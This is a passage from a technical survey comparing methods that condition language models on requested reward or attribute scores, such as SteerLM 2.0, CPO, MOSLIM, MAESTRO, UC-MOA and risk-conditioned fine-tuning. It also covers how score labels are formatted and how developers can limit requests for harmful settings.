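After SFT, texts written for the two extreme levels scored too close to the middle. PPO closed 37 percent of the gap for elementary school and 53 percent for college. The average error fell from 8.81 to 5.55 points, while a measure of overlap with the original text fell from 60.5 to 57.0. Part of the remaining error may be an artifact, because each target is the midpoint of a range, and a text near the edge of that range still counts as the right level. The best result came from a reward for using vocabulary typical of the level. A bell-curve reward like the one Ribeiro and colleagues used left an error of 6.39, perhaps because the curve is nearly flat far from its peak and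 gives little guidance there.

PPO made no real difference to how closely reviews matched the requested sentiment. Gu and colleagues asked for restaurant and shop reviews at one to five stars, and the average error stayed at about 0.22 stars. SFT had already come close at the extremes, producing 1.20 stars for a request of one and 4.94 for a request of five. SFT alone is sometimes enough, and a developer can check by plotting the response curve before adding another stage of training.

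### SteerLM 2.0: training towards the ideal distribution

Wang and colleagues revised SteerLM in the HelpSteer2 paper because the original doesn't make responses follow the attributes in the prompt. They start from Bayes' rule, with the attribute scores $a$ in place of a single reward:

$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x).$$

The original SteerLM tries to learn the left side of Bayes' rule from examples, while SteerLM 2.0 calculates the right side for each response it samples. An ordinary SFT model without attributes supplies $P(y\mid x)$. The reward model supplies $P(a\mid x,y)$, but it predicts a single number for each attribute, and Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possible score. Wang and colleagues therefore convert each prediction into a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve whose width is chosen to match the spread in the training data. For example, a predicted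 3 out of 4 becomes a curve centered on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

Training then minimizes the KL divergence from this ideal distribution to the model $Q_\theta$. The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, writes ten responses to each prompt, and each update follows

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(w_i-b_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x),\qquad w_i\propto\frac{P(a\mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i\mid x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)},\qquad b_i\propto\frac{Q_\theta(y_i\mid a,x)}{Q'(y_i\mid a,x)}.$$

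Among the ten responses, $w_i$ is the share of probability that response $i$ should have, and $b_i$ is the share the model currently gives it, so the $w_i$ and the $b_i$ each add up to 1. At the start $Q_\theta$ and $Q'$ are the same model, so every $b_i$ is 0.1. A response that fits the requested attributes well might have $w_i=0.3$, and training raises its probability with a weight of 0.2. One that misses them might have $w_i=0.02$, and training lowers its probability with a weight of $-0.08$, whereas ordinary SFT has no negative weights.

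*BRAIn* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the subtraction. They point out that with $w_i$ alone, every sampled response gets a positive weight, so training makes the bad ones more likely too. They prove that the version with $b_i$ minimizes a form of KL divergence that reaches zero only when the model matches the ideal distribution, and they report a large improvement from the subtraction. Their method has no score in the prompt and always aims for "good" responses, while SteerLM 2.0 adds the requested attributes.

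SteerLM 2.0 corrects errors in learning the conditional distribution, but it doesn't push the model beyond that distribution. If the reward model's scores are uncertain, the ideal distribution for a 4 still includes some responses that don't deserve one. Wang and colleagues show that their loss reduces to ordinary SFT when the training data already follow the ideal distribution, with prompts and attributes paired independently. Real data rarely meet these conditions, since some prompts get mostly good answers and others mostly bad ones.

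The weights $w_i$ may also vary widely between responses. They contain the ratio of two models' probabilities for a whole response, which is a product over hundreds of tokens. If the log of that ratio differs by 5 nats between two responses, one gets about 150 times the weight of the other, before accounting for their attribute scores.

Wang and colleagues trained for only one request, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence set to 4 and complexity and verbosity set to 2. They ran two rounds on 20,000 prompts with these values. Their benchmark results therefore measure response quality at one setting and can't show whether the model follows a changing request, even though they revised SteerLM for that purpose.

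### Controllable Preference Optimization: pairs that depend on the request

*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested several score levels. Its prompts begin with tags such as "Helpfulness: 5" for up to three objectives (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness). The model should match the requested level for each objective named in the prompt and do as well as possible on the others.

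The first stage is SFT on 114,000 examples, including scored responses with matching tags. The second uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, without a separate reward model during training. The new part is that "better" depends on the tags. Each response has a rating $p_i$ for each objective. If the prompt requests level $c_i$, the response earns

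$$g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the prompt names objective } i,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the response with the higher weighted sum of the $g_i$ wins the pair. Let $h(y)$ be the amount by which this stage of training has raised the log-probability of response $y$, given the prompt and its tags, above its value in the model after SFT. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big),$$

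where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, $\beta$ a positive constant, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

If two answers are equally honest but have helpfulness scores of 5 and 2, the first is preferred when the prompt requests a 5 and the second when it requests a 2. The model therefore can't do well on both prompts without using the tag. An answer that matches the requested score can still lose to a more honest one. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and weighted the objectives equally, so one extra point of honesty makes up for missing the requested helpfulness by two levels.

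They trained Mistral 7B on 120,000 such pairs and compared it with the SFT-only model and with one trained by SFT followed by ordinary DPO. GPT-4 scored the helpfulness of the answers on MT Bench from 1 to 10.

| Requested helpfulness | SFT with tags | Then ordinary DPO | Then DPO that depends on the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 |
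| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 |

With direct training, the gap between the lowest and highest settings grew from 2.15 points to 5.63. For harmlessness, which had only two settings, it grew from 1.2 points to 6.1. This is good evidence that direct training makes a model more responsive to the requested score. Ordinary DPO nearly erased the control learned in SFT, because it rewards the better answer regardless of the tag.

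However, almost all of the added range is at the bottom. Tag-dependent training taught the model to write bad answers on request, but raised the score at the top setting by only 0.29 over SFT and 0.09 over ordinary DPO. The steps are also uneven, with more than three points added between settings 2 and 3 and almost nothing between 4 and 5. For honesty, a request for 3 even scored lower than a request for 2 (6.32 versus 6.86).

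The model's best average over the three objectives was 7.69, with each test using its matching tag (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness). The best DPO variant that Guo and colleagues trained on the same data averaged 6.71. With one tag throughout, the model averaged between 5.92 and 6.71. The harmlessness tag gave the lowest average because helpfulness on ordinary questions fell to 4.09. Getting 7.69 therefore requires knowing what kind of question is coming and choosing the tag to suit it.

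Leaving out a tag can be dangerous. Guo and colleagues asked the model how to hide money from law enforcement, with helpfulness and honesty set to 5 and no harmlessness tag. It recommended offshore accounts, trusts, shell companies, cryptocurrencies and precious metals. When harmlessness was also set to 5, it replied that hiding the money was illegal and suggested lawful ways to manage wealth. The formula for $g_i$ maximizes any objective the prompt doesn't name, so it should have prevented the first answer. A likely reason it didn't is that the main dataset has ratings for helpfulness and honesty but no safety data, so most pairs contain no information about harm. The test of resistance to malicious prompts showed a similar pattern, with a harmlessness score of 3.37 under the helpfulness tag and 7.30 under the harmlessness tag. A developer could add the harmlessness tag to every prompt by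 default, but this would make the model somewhat less helpful.

### MOSLIM: a reward for landing in the right class

In *MOSLIM*, Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025) drop the supervised stage that trains on scores. They argue that developers use SFT mainly to teach skills such as mathematics and coding, where it is hard to define a "harmless" or "honest" answer. Their method starts from any finished SFT model and teaches it to follow the tags by reinforcement learning alone.

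In place of a reward model that returns a number, they train a classifier with a separate output for each objective. It reads a question and an answer and gives a probability for each *intensity*, their word for the level. The language model then practices on 34,000 prompts, each with one to three randomly chosen objectives and a random intensity for each. The classifier sees the answer without the tags, and the reward is

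$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i\,\frac{p_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $k$ is the number of objectives, $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for the requested level, and $m_i$ is 1 if the prompt names the objective and 0 otherwise. The running average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ put all levels on the same scale. Without them, the model could earn easy rewards on any level that the classifier assigns to nearly everything.

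Zhang and colleagues compared MOSLIM with Rewards-in-Context (RiC), training both from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They repeated the comparison with one, two, three or five label levels for helpfulness and honesty, keeping harmlessness at two.

| Levels of helpfulness and honesty | Helpfulness, RiC | Helpfulness, MOSLIM | Honesty, RiC | Honesty, MOSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 3.16 |
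| 2 | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.00 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 2.95 | 3.08 |
| 5 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.88 | 3.01 |

MOSLIM scored higher than RiC every time, but its lead in helpfulness shrank from 0.38 with the coarsest labels to 0.15 with the finest, where control over the level should matter most. Its lead in harmlessness was always 0.01. Its lead in honesty is also doubtful, because the paper gives two sets of results for what appears to be the same MOSLIM model. With two levels, for example, its honesty score is 3.12 in one set and 3.25 in the other, a difference as large as its lead over RiC. Rewarded Soups and multi-objective RLHF did worse than RiC, with helpfulness scores of 2.60 and 2.00 on the finest labels.

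The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the choice between MOSLIM and RiC. The MOSLIM results above used PPO. On the coarsest labels, replacing PPO with a version of DPO that trains on fresh samples raised helpfulness from 3.54 to 3.82. On the finest labels, RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method without a value function, did best, scoring 3.37 against PPO's 3.14. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter classifier with a 72-billion-parameter one raised PPO's helpfulness to 3.63 on the coarsest labels and 3.29 on the finest.

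These figures measure the quality of the answers. Only one experiment, on the DPO version with five levels, varied the requested score. As the requested helpfulness rose from 1 to 5, the measured score rose from 2.5 to 3.8, and honesty rose from 2.51 to 3.79. The model does respond to the request, but raising it by four levels adds only about 1.3 points to the measured score. Harmlessness barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.77. Guo and colleagues' model had a much wider range in helpfulness, although the scales differ, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

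### How finely a classifier can tell levels apart

MOSLIM's classifier may explain the narrow range. Zhang and colleagues measured how often classifiers of three sizes picked the right intensity.

| Levels of helpfulness and honesty | 7 billion parameters | 57 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

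The fall from 0.96 to 0.38 exaggerates the problem a little. In the first row, helpfulness and honesty have only one level each, so the classifier only has to predict intensity for harmlessness. The 0.72 for two levels is a fairer starting point. Even so, 0.38 is poor when a random guess among five levels is right 20 percent of the time, and making the classifier ten times larger added only 9 percentage points.

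A model can still learn from such a classifier. Reinforcement learning averages over many samples, so the right level only has to receive more reward on average than the wrong ones. Accuracy also counts a near miss as a complete failure, whereas a classifier that splits its probability between 3 and 4 gives partial reward for both, which is sensible. But if the classifier can barely distinguish a 3 from a 4, a model that writes a 4 when the user requested a 3 loses very little reward, so training can separate the ends of the scale without clearly separating the middle levels.

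Supervised methods have the same limit, because they need a rater to label their data. A rater that is wrong 62 percent of the time mislabels most of the training text. The labels may also be part of the problem. GPT-4 produced the helpfulness and honesty ratings that MOSLIM's classifiers learned from, yet when Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 classify answers into two levels, it was up to 20 points less accurate than the 72-billion-parameter classifier. The instructions differed, but the gap suggests that GPT-4 can't reliably reproduce its own ratings. HelpSteer2's human annotators had similar trouble with complexity and verbosity. On this evidence, two or three well-separated levels would serve most users better than a ten-point scale, unless the score comes from an exact formula, such as one for readability.

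### MAESTRO: choosing which requests to practice

MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, puts preference weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. The percentages are the relative importance of each objective, so an output can't be checked against "80% harmless" as it can against a requested helpfulness of 3. PPO trains the model on the sum of the rewards, weighted by those percentages, so MAESTRO doesn't need to convert weights into requested rewards as Rewards-in-Context does.

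Training of this kind has to decide which weights to practice on. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed choice worked everywhere. Practicing mostly on balanced weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness with helpfulness but the worst for humor with helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the choice as it goes. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of numbers that sum to one, whose parameters $\alpha_i$ determine where the draws cluster. After each batch it updates them by

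$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta\,\hat g_i},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\hat g_i$ estimates how much a larger $\alpha_i$ would raise the model's score. Weights that the model already handles well become rarer, and those it handles badly become more common.

For this update, the score comes from a smoothed ranking of the responses within the batch. Quark similarly uses ranks so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. A response scores well if it ranks high on the objectives weighted heavily in its prompt. The average rank is the same for every objective, so the batch as a whole scores above average only if responses follow their prompts' weights. In effect, MAESTRO trains the model most on the requests it ignores.

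Lee and colleagues tested 11 sets of weights and compared each method's lowest weighted reward. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, this was 0.76 for MAESTRO and 0.02 for RiC. The best competitor, Bone Soups, a refinement of Rewarded Soups, scored 0.41. For humor and helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 1.08, RiC −0.05 and Bone Soups 0.67. MAESTRO had no advantage on summaries (−0.28, against −0.24 for RiC and −0.18 for Bone Soups), probably because the two rewards there hardly conflict. The adaptive choice of weights accounts for only part of MAESTRO's gains. Compared with the best fixed choice, it helped modestly on harmlessness with helpfulness and much more on humor with helpfulness.

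The model also learned something about percentages that applied beyond the objectives it was trained on. Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of objectives and then, without retraining, named the other pair in the prompt. Its responses covered four to five times the range of the original model's responses to the same prompts. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time.

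### The reply from supervised training

Supporters of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) object that PPO is less stable, uses more resources and needs extra components. PPO has to keep generating new responses during training and, as Pandey and colleagues note, keep additional networks in memory, such as the value function. With SFT, a rater scores each response once, and the developer can reuse the labels in every later run.

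The measured training times don't clearly favor SFT. Zhang and colleagues report 164 GPU hours for MOSLIM and 300 for RiC, and MAESTRO also took less than half as long as RiC. But these times depend heavily on the settings. MOSLIM made a single pass over 34,000 prompts, while RiC trained for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples, and nobody has shown that it needs that many steps.

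The objection about stability has better support. Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO, an earlier method that puts weights in the prompt and trains with DPO on the model's own responses. Its outputs hardly changed with the weights, even after four rounds of training. In each pair, the method prefers the response with the higher weighted reward. If one response is better on both objectives, it is preferred under any weights, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. Outputs did vary in the original MO-ODPO experiments, which used a larger model and longer training. Direct training, like imitation, therefore needs varied responses to the same prompt. Guo and colleagues' SFT model had a narrower range than their final model, but its helpfulness rose steadily with each increase in the requested score.

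SFT's simplicity is a weaker argument for it than it seems, because a developer can add preference training afterwards, as Guo and colleagues did, and keep the SFT model if the second stage fails. The value of adding it depends on which scores people will request. A chatbot that always requests the top score would have gained 0.29 points out of 10 from their second stage, and 0.20 of those points would have come from ordinary DPO. A game that needs a convincingly unhelpful character would have gained far more, because answers requested at the lowest helpfulness scored 4.48 before that stage and 1.29 after it.

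## Whether buckets or written numbers work better

Whatever the training method, a developer has to decide how to write the score. Suppose a reward model puts an answer about resetting a router 1.2 standard deviations above average for helpfulness, which beats 88 percent of the data. The three main methods would write that score like this:

| Method | Text before the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
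| Quark | The reward token $r_5$, then "How do I reset my router?" | Hold the reset button for ten seconds. |
| SteerLM | "How do I reset my router?", then `quality:8,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:1,violence:0,helpfulness:8,not_appropriate:0` | Hold the reset button for ten seconds. |
| Rewards-in-Context | "How do I reset my router?", then `harmless score 0.3 helpful score 1.2` | Hold the reset button for ten seconds. |

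All three labels are discrete, including those in Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which rounds its rewards to one decimal. They differ in how many levels they have, whether the levels share digits, and whether a level stands for a rank or a value. People still often describe this as a choice between discrete and continuous labels. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), for example, criticizes RiC for relying on "a continuous reward space".

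### Three choices in one

| Method | Levels | Form | Meaning of a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 5 in the main tests | Learned token | Rank within the pool |
| SteerLM | 10 per attribute | One digit | Value on a fixed scale |
| RiC | About 81 per reward | Sign, digits and decimal point | Distance from the dataset's average |

A token for one of five equally common buckets carries $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, of information about the reward. If rewards follow a normal distribution, a label with one decimal carries

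$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)+\log 10 \approx 1.42+2.30=3.72 \text{ nats},$$

as much as 41 equally common labels would.

The extra detail separates responses that Quark would label the same. With normally distributed rewards, the top fifth starts at 0.84, so responses at 0.9 and 3.0 get the same token. More labels also mean fewer examples for each. In a dataset of 160,000 responses, Quark's top bucket would hold 32,000. RiC would spread nearly the same responses over 32 labels, from 0.9 to 4.0, with about two examples at 4.0.

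A fine grid needs some link between neighboring levels, which digits can provide. A learned token starts out unrelated to its neighbors, and training updates its embedding only on examples that contain it. This does no harm with five buckets, whose order the model in Lu and colleagues' experiments learned from the data alone. With 81 learned tokens, though, the ones at the extremes would hardly train.

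Shared digits are an unreliable sign that two scores are close in value. The labels 1.2 and 1.3 look alike, but 1.9 and 2.0 are just as close and have no digit in common, while 1.2 and −1.2 are far apart and differ only in sign. The model has to know what the digits mean, which it may have learned from ordinary text, and apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar kind of label.

The third choice, between ranks and values, matters most when the data change during training. As Quark's pool improved, the text from every bucket became less toxic, even the worst. A request for bucket 1 therefore means milder text late in training than at the start. A RiC reward of −1.0 keeps its meaning as long as the developer normalizes rewards with the original average and standard deviation.

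A developer can combine these choices differently, for example by writing a rank in digits, such as "percentile 88", or by using learned tokens for fixed values, as Korbak and colleagues did with their "good" and "bad" tokens. So when one method beats another, the form of its labels is only one of several possible reasons.

### Requests above the range of the data

A user of RiC can ask for a score of 5.0 even if no response in the data scored that high. If the model has learned how answers change as the number goes up, it might continue the pattern and write a better answer than any it has seen. Quark doesn't allow this kind of request because it has no token for a sixth bucket.

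Yang and colleagues consider extrapolation an advantage of their format. When they trained a model on a single reward, its responses earned higher rewards as the requested values rose, and they conclude that it has "the potential to extrapolate to larger desired rewards". They object to SteerLM's small set of whole numbers because it may limit a model's ability to extrapolate.

The objection confuses rounding scores with capping them. An unbounded reward can keep going up even if it is rounded to whole numbers. SteerLM's scores can't, because its scale has a maximum, which raters already give to good answers. A 10 would have no meaning on a scale that ends at 9, however finely the developer divided it.

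RiC also makes little use of its ability to request rewards beyond the training data. Its software caps requests at about 4, which is near the edge of the data for any single reward. Only combinations go beyond the data, such as 4.0 on two conflicting rewards. The evidence on these combinations is discouraging, since RiC's two better conversion rules performed almost the same even though one requests much higher rewards.

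A developer who wants extrapolation could skip text altogether and feed the reward in as a real number. The Decision Transformer does this with its return-to-go. In the simplest version, a small layer turns a reward $r$ into an embedding

$$e(r)=r\,a+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned lists of numbers. All rewards then lie on one line, so 1.9 and 2.0 are automatically neighbors, and 4.5 lies just beyond 4.0. Supporters of this approach also hope for faster training, since no information disappears in rounding, but that is a hypothesis.

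The layer guarantees only that the input changes smoothly. The rest of the network has never processed an embedding that far along the line and may respond badly. The Decision Transformer's result in Seaquest shows that extrapolation is possible, but one game is weak evidence that it will work in text, where a better answer may require knowledge the model lacks. A real-number input also requires changes to the model's code, while a written number works with any model that reads text.

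Quark reaches higher rewards through repeated sampling rather than by having the developer type a larger number. This takes more computation, but the developer can see from the scores whether it worked.

### UC-MOA: an index in place of rewards

The opposite view is that models handle numbers too poorly for decimals to be useful. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model conditioned on several rewards must identify the responses numerically closest to the user's request, and that language models often fail at such fine comparisons. They cite Levy and Geva, who found that models encode numbers digit by digit in base 10. If so, a model may not represent 1.9 and 2.0 as close.

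RiC only needs the model to write similar answers for similar numbers, not to calculate distances, so this worry is reasonable but overstated. Yang and colleagues' single-reward test suggests that the model's answers do track the numbers at least roughly. Cheng and colleagues don't measure how well their models read decimals.

Their method, UC-MOA, replaces the rewards with the index of a *utility function*, a formula that turns a set of rewards into one number for how much a certain kind of user would like the response. One function might care mostly about harmlessness and another might want a balance. The method works as follows:

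1. Train ten small neural networks as utility functions. Each takes the rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a number that rises whenever any reward rises. Training pushes each function away from the one most like it, in both its values and its slopes, so that the ten cover a variety of preferences.
2. Score every response in the dataset with all ten functions, and convert each score to a percentile among all the scores from that function.
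3. Label the response with the index of the function that gives it the highest percentile.
4. Fine-tune the model to write the response from the prompt and the index.
5. Sample new responses, label them in the same way, keep the good ones and train again.

Step 2 needs percentiles because the functions have different scales. If one function returned values from 0.6 to 0.9 and another from 0 to 0.5, comparing the raw values would give every response the first label.

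Suppose there are three functions and two responses:

| Response | Percentile, mostly harmless | Percentile, balanced | Percentile, mostly helpful | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 60 | 30 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 15 | 2 |

Response B scores below 80 percent of the data on every function, but it still gets a label, because its percentile is higher on one function than on the others. The index therefore indicates what kind of trade-off a response makes but reveals little about its quality. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the winning percentile is only 67.67. RiC's labels would show that B is a poor response, and Quark would put it in a low bucket.

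To use the model, someone has to choose an index. A user can give preference weights, which the software converts linearly into target rewards. It then picks the function that returns the largest value for those targets. As written, this step compares raw values, so it has the scale problem that the percentiles were supposed to solve. Instead of giving weights, the user can score a few sample responses, and the software then picks the function whose values best match those scores.

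Cheng and colleagues also prove that each index gives a Pareto-optimal model, in a strong sense that accounts for the whole distribution of rewards. But they assume that the model conditioned on index $i$ already maximizes the average value of function $i$. Supervised fine-tuning instead imitates the responses that carry the label, including ones like B, so the theorem describes the goal of the training rather than its result.

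### What UC-MOA's results show about symbols

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the same conversations and Reddit summaries as RiC, and used RiC's published code for the baselines. Across six pairs of rewards, their method, UC-MOA, generally achieved better trade-offs between the two average rewards than the other methods, though on some pairs it beat RiC only along parts of the curve.

A small user study also tested UC-MOA on five prompts that asked for both humor and useful content, such as a funny explanation of quantum computing for a 12-year-old. For each prompt, twelve volunteers saw one response from each method and chose the one that was better on both counts. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes. If the methods were equally good, the reported chance of such a lopsided result would be below 0.1 percent.

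That calculation treats the 60 votes as independent, but all twelve people judged the same five pairs, so one lucky response could win twelve votes. If each prompt counts as one trial, even the strongest possible result, one method winning all five, would happen by chance one time in 16. The prompts also asked for humor in plain words, and any chat model can follow that request without a special label.

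Another test checked whether the model follows the index it is given. The researchers requested the ninth function and evaluated the responses with all ten. The ninth gave the highest average, 0.68 on a normalized scale, and the others gave between 0.49 and 0.58. The model may have followed the index, or the ninth function may give high values to most responses. To tell which, the researchers would need to compare the ninth function's values when the user requests the ninth index with its values when the user requests a different one.

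UC-MOA was also cheaper to train. The figures are GPU hours for ten sets of preference weights.

| Method | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 726.5 | 216.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| RiC | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| UC-MOA, two online rounds | 11.3 | 2.8 |

The form of the label can't explain this difference, because an index saves only a few tokens per prompt. Training settings are a more likely cause. UC-MOA lists 1,000 samples for online generation, while RiC generated 20,000 responses per round.

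None of the ablations isolates the form of the label either. Cheng and colleagues got worse results when they removed the online rounds, and slightly worse results with 5 utility functions than with 10 or 15, which were about equal. Replacing the learned functions with simple weighted sums also made the results worse. This suggests that some of UC-MOA's advantage comes from its choice of utility functions, which is unrelated to how well a model reads decimals.

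The "symbolic token" in UC-MOA may not be a new symbol. In the format that Cheng and colleagues print, a fixed marker is followed by the index, written as a number. If the model reads that number as ordinary text, UC-MOA still uses digits, but as names, like the numbers on bus routes. In that case, UC-MOA and RiC both write digits, and the comparison between them varies the number of labels, what the labels mean, how users choose them and the amount of online sampling.

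### Putting the number into the parameters

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing written numbers in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Their number is a risk level, which sets how much weight the model should give its worst responses. Because this number isn't a reward, and because they train with PPO instead of imitation, the results apply to reward conditioning only by analogy.

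The risk level $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of responses, starting from the worst, that count toward the score. With 64 responses to a prompt and $\alpha=0.2$, the score is the average reward of the worst 13. A small $\alpha$ makes the model avoid rare but very bad responses, while an $\alpha$ near 1 makes it improve the average response. Liu and colleagues trained on five levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) and tested on the four halfway between them.

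They compared three ways of giving the model its risk level. The simplest puts a sentence or two before the prompt, stating the value of $\alpha$ and explaining that lower values mean stricter safety. They added the explanation because the bare number "may be difficult for the model to interpret", and found that this made the responses more consistent.

The other two methods change the model's parameters. A small network reads $\alpha$ as a real number and returns five weights $m_\alpha^1,\dots,m_\alpha^5$ that sum to one. The conditioned parameters are then

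$$\theta^\alpha=\theta^{\text{ref}}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}m_\alpha^k\,\Delta\theta^k,$$

where $\theta^{\text{ref}}$ are the original parameters and each $\Delta\theta^k$ is a learned adjustment. One version adjusts the attention layers throughout the model, and the other adjusts only the final layer, which produces the token probabilities.

Both parameter methods generally beat the written prompt on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, avoiding toxic text and writing positive film reviews. This held for models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The attention version did slightly better than the other, but Liu and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The attention version added only about 1 percent more parameters, and training time on the smaller model was about the same as with the written prompt.

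The table gives scores for the 70-million-parameter model on avoiding harmful answers, at the four levels absent from training. Higher is better.

| Training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Attention version, one model for all levels | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Earlier method, one model trained only for 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
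| Attention version with one adjustment instead of five | 7.34 | 8.21 | 8.60 | 8.68 |

The conditioned model nearly matched four models, each trained for one level, but so did the single model trained only for 0.1, which had no risk level in its input. On this task, being very cautious works about as well at every level, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the conditioned model can interpolate. On the film reviews, which are a better test, the conditioned model scored 0.90 at level 0.8 and the model trained only for 0.1 scored 0.79.

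The model in the last row can't respond to $\alpha$, because its weights must sum to one and it has only one weight, which is therefore always 1. Liu and colleagues present the row as a test of how much capacity the conditioning needs, but it shows what happens when one fixed model trains for five goals at once. The gap of 1.20 points at level 0.2 is partly the value of telling the model which goal applies, though some of it may also come from this model having fewer parameters to train.

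Varying the requested level while always measuring the worst fifth of responses gives better evidence of interpolation. The score was 8.55 at a requested level of 0.16, 7.12 at 0.34 and 6.12 at 0.46, and none of these levels occurred in training. The score fell smoothly as the requested level rose, apart from a small reversal at the cautious end. A model can therefore learn a usable scale from five points if it receives the number as a quantity.

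Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let $V(\alpha)$ be the model's score at level $\alpha$ and $V^*(\alpha)$ the best possible score. If the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every trained level, then at every level in between,

$$V^*(\alpha)-V(\alpha)\le\varepsilon+2Lh,$$

where $h$ is the spacing between trained levels and $L$ limits how fast the scores can change with $\alpha$. Their formula makes $L$ at least ten times the full range of the rewards when the lowest level is 0.1. With a spacing of 0.2, the second term is at least four times that range, so the theorem guarantees nothing for their own experiment.

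The proof is still useful for thinking about formats because it assumes that the model's probabilities change gradually with $\alpha$. A network that takes in a real number tends to behave this way, but a model that reads "0.5" and "0.6" as text has to learn that these different strings call for similar behavior.

The theorem covers only levels inside the trained range. When Liu and colleagues trained only on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the score at 0.8 was 9.01 instead of 9.19. This drop is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and even the model trained only for 0.1 did well at 0.8 on this task. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against extrapolation.

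The parameter methods differ from written numbers in two ways, since they take the number as a quantity instead of text and apply it directly to the model's layers instead of through the prompt. Comparing the two therefore isn't enough to conclude that written numbers are bad. Liu and colleagues also didn't try a learned token for each level. Such tokens might have worked well at the five trained levels, but a user who wanted 0.2 would have had no token for it, except perhaps an average of the two neighboring embeddings.

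### Comparisons that change less at once

A few other results vary one choice at a time. In one, the HelpSteer rater did better with quantities than with digits. This may not apply to a conditioned model, which only takes scores as input, because a rater has to produce them.

The evidence on the number of levels is mixed, though more levels help when the scorer can distinguish them. Finer buckets made Quark's text less toxic, but finer labels made RiC's answers slightly less helpful in the MOSLIM experiments, perhaps because the extra levels were mostly noise.

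A direct test of the form of the labels would be cheap. A developer could take one dataset, divide it into five buckets and train three models that differ only in how they write the bucket:

- The first uses five learned tokens.
- The second uses the digits 1 to 5 in order.
- The third uses the same digits in a scrambled order, so that 3 might mean the best bucket and 5 the second worst.

If the second model beats the third, its knowledge of numbers helps. Repeating the test with 81 levels would show whether that knowledge helps more when each level has few examples, as it should if the argument for digits is right. With five buckets that each have many examples, all three models would probably do about equally well.

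### Deleting a setting before release

Any model that can aim for a good score can also aim for a bad one, and the form of the label affects what developers can do about this. Each of Quark's reward tokens is one row in the embedding table. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the rows for the most toxic buckets before releasing a model, so that nobody can use those tokens to request toxic text. The model keeps the benefit of having trained on bad examples.

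Lu and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the reward token for toxic text doesn't fully prevent bad behavior. The rest of the network has still trained on toxic text, and someone with the model's parameters could probably recover the token by training a new embedding on a few toxic examples. For GPT-2 large, that means learning 1,280 numbers and leaving all other parameters unchanged. Deletion is therefore most useful against casual misuse. Lu and colleagues consider the added danger of their method minimal, since people who want a toxic model can already fine-tune one.

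A developer can't do the same with a written score, because the 9 in `toxicity:9` is also the token that the model uses in dates and prices, and deleting it would break the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, software can reject harmful requests before they reach it, the kind of check Yang and colleagues recommend. But people who can download the model can write whatever scores they like.

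UC-MOA avoids part of the problem because no index represents a preference for harm. Each index refers to a utility function that rises with every reward. In RiC, by contrast, a user can request harmful answers by setting a low harmlessness score. A UC-MOA model may still give harmful answers when prompted with an index that mostly rewards helpfulness, because the training examples for that index can include helpful replies to dangerous questions.

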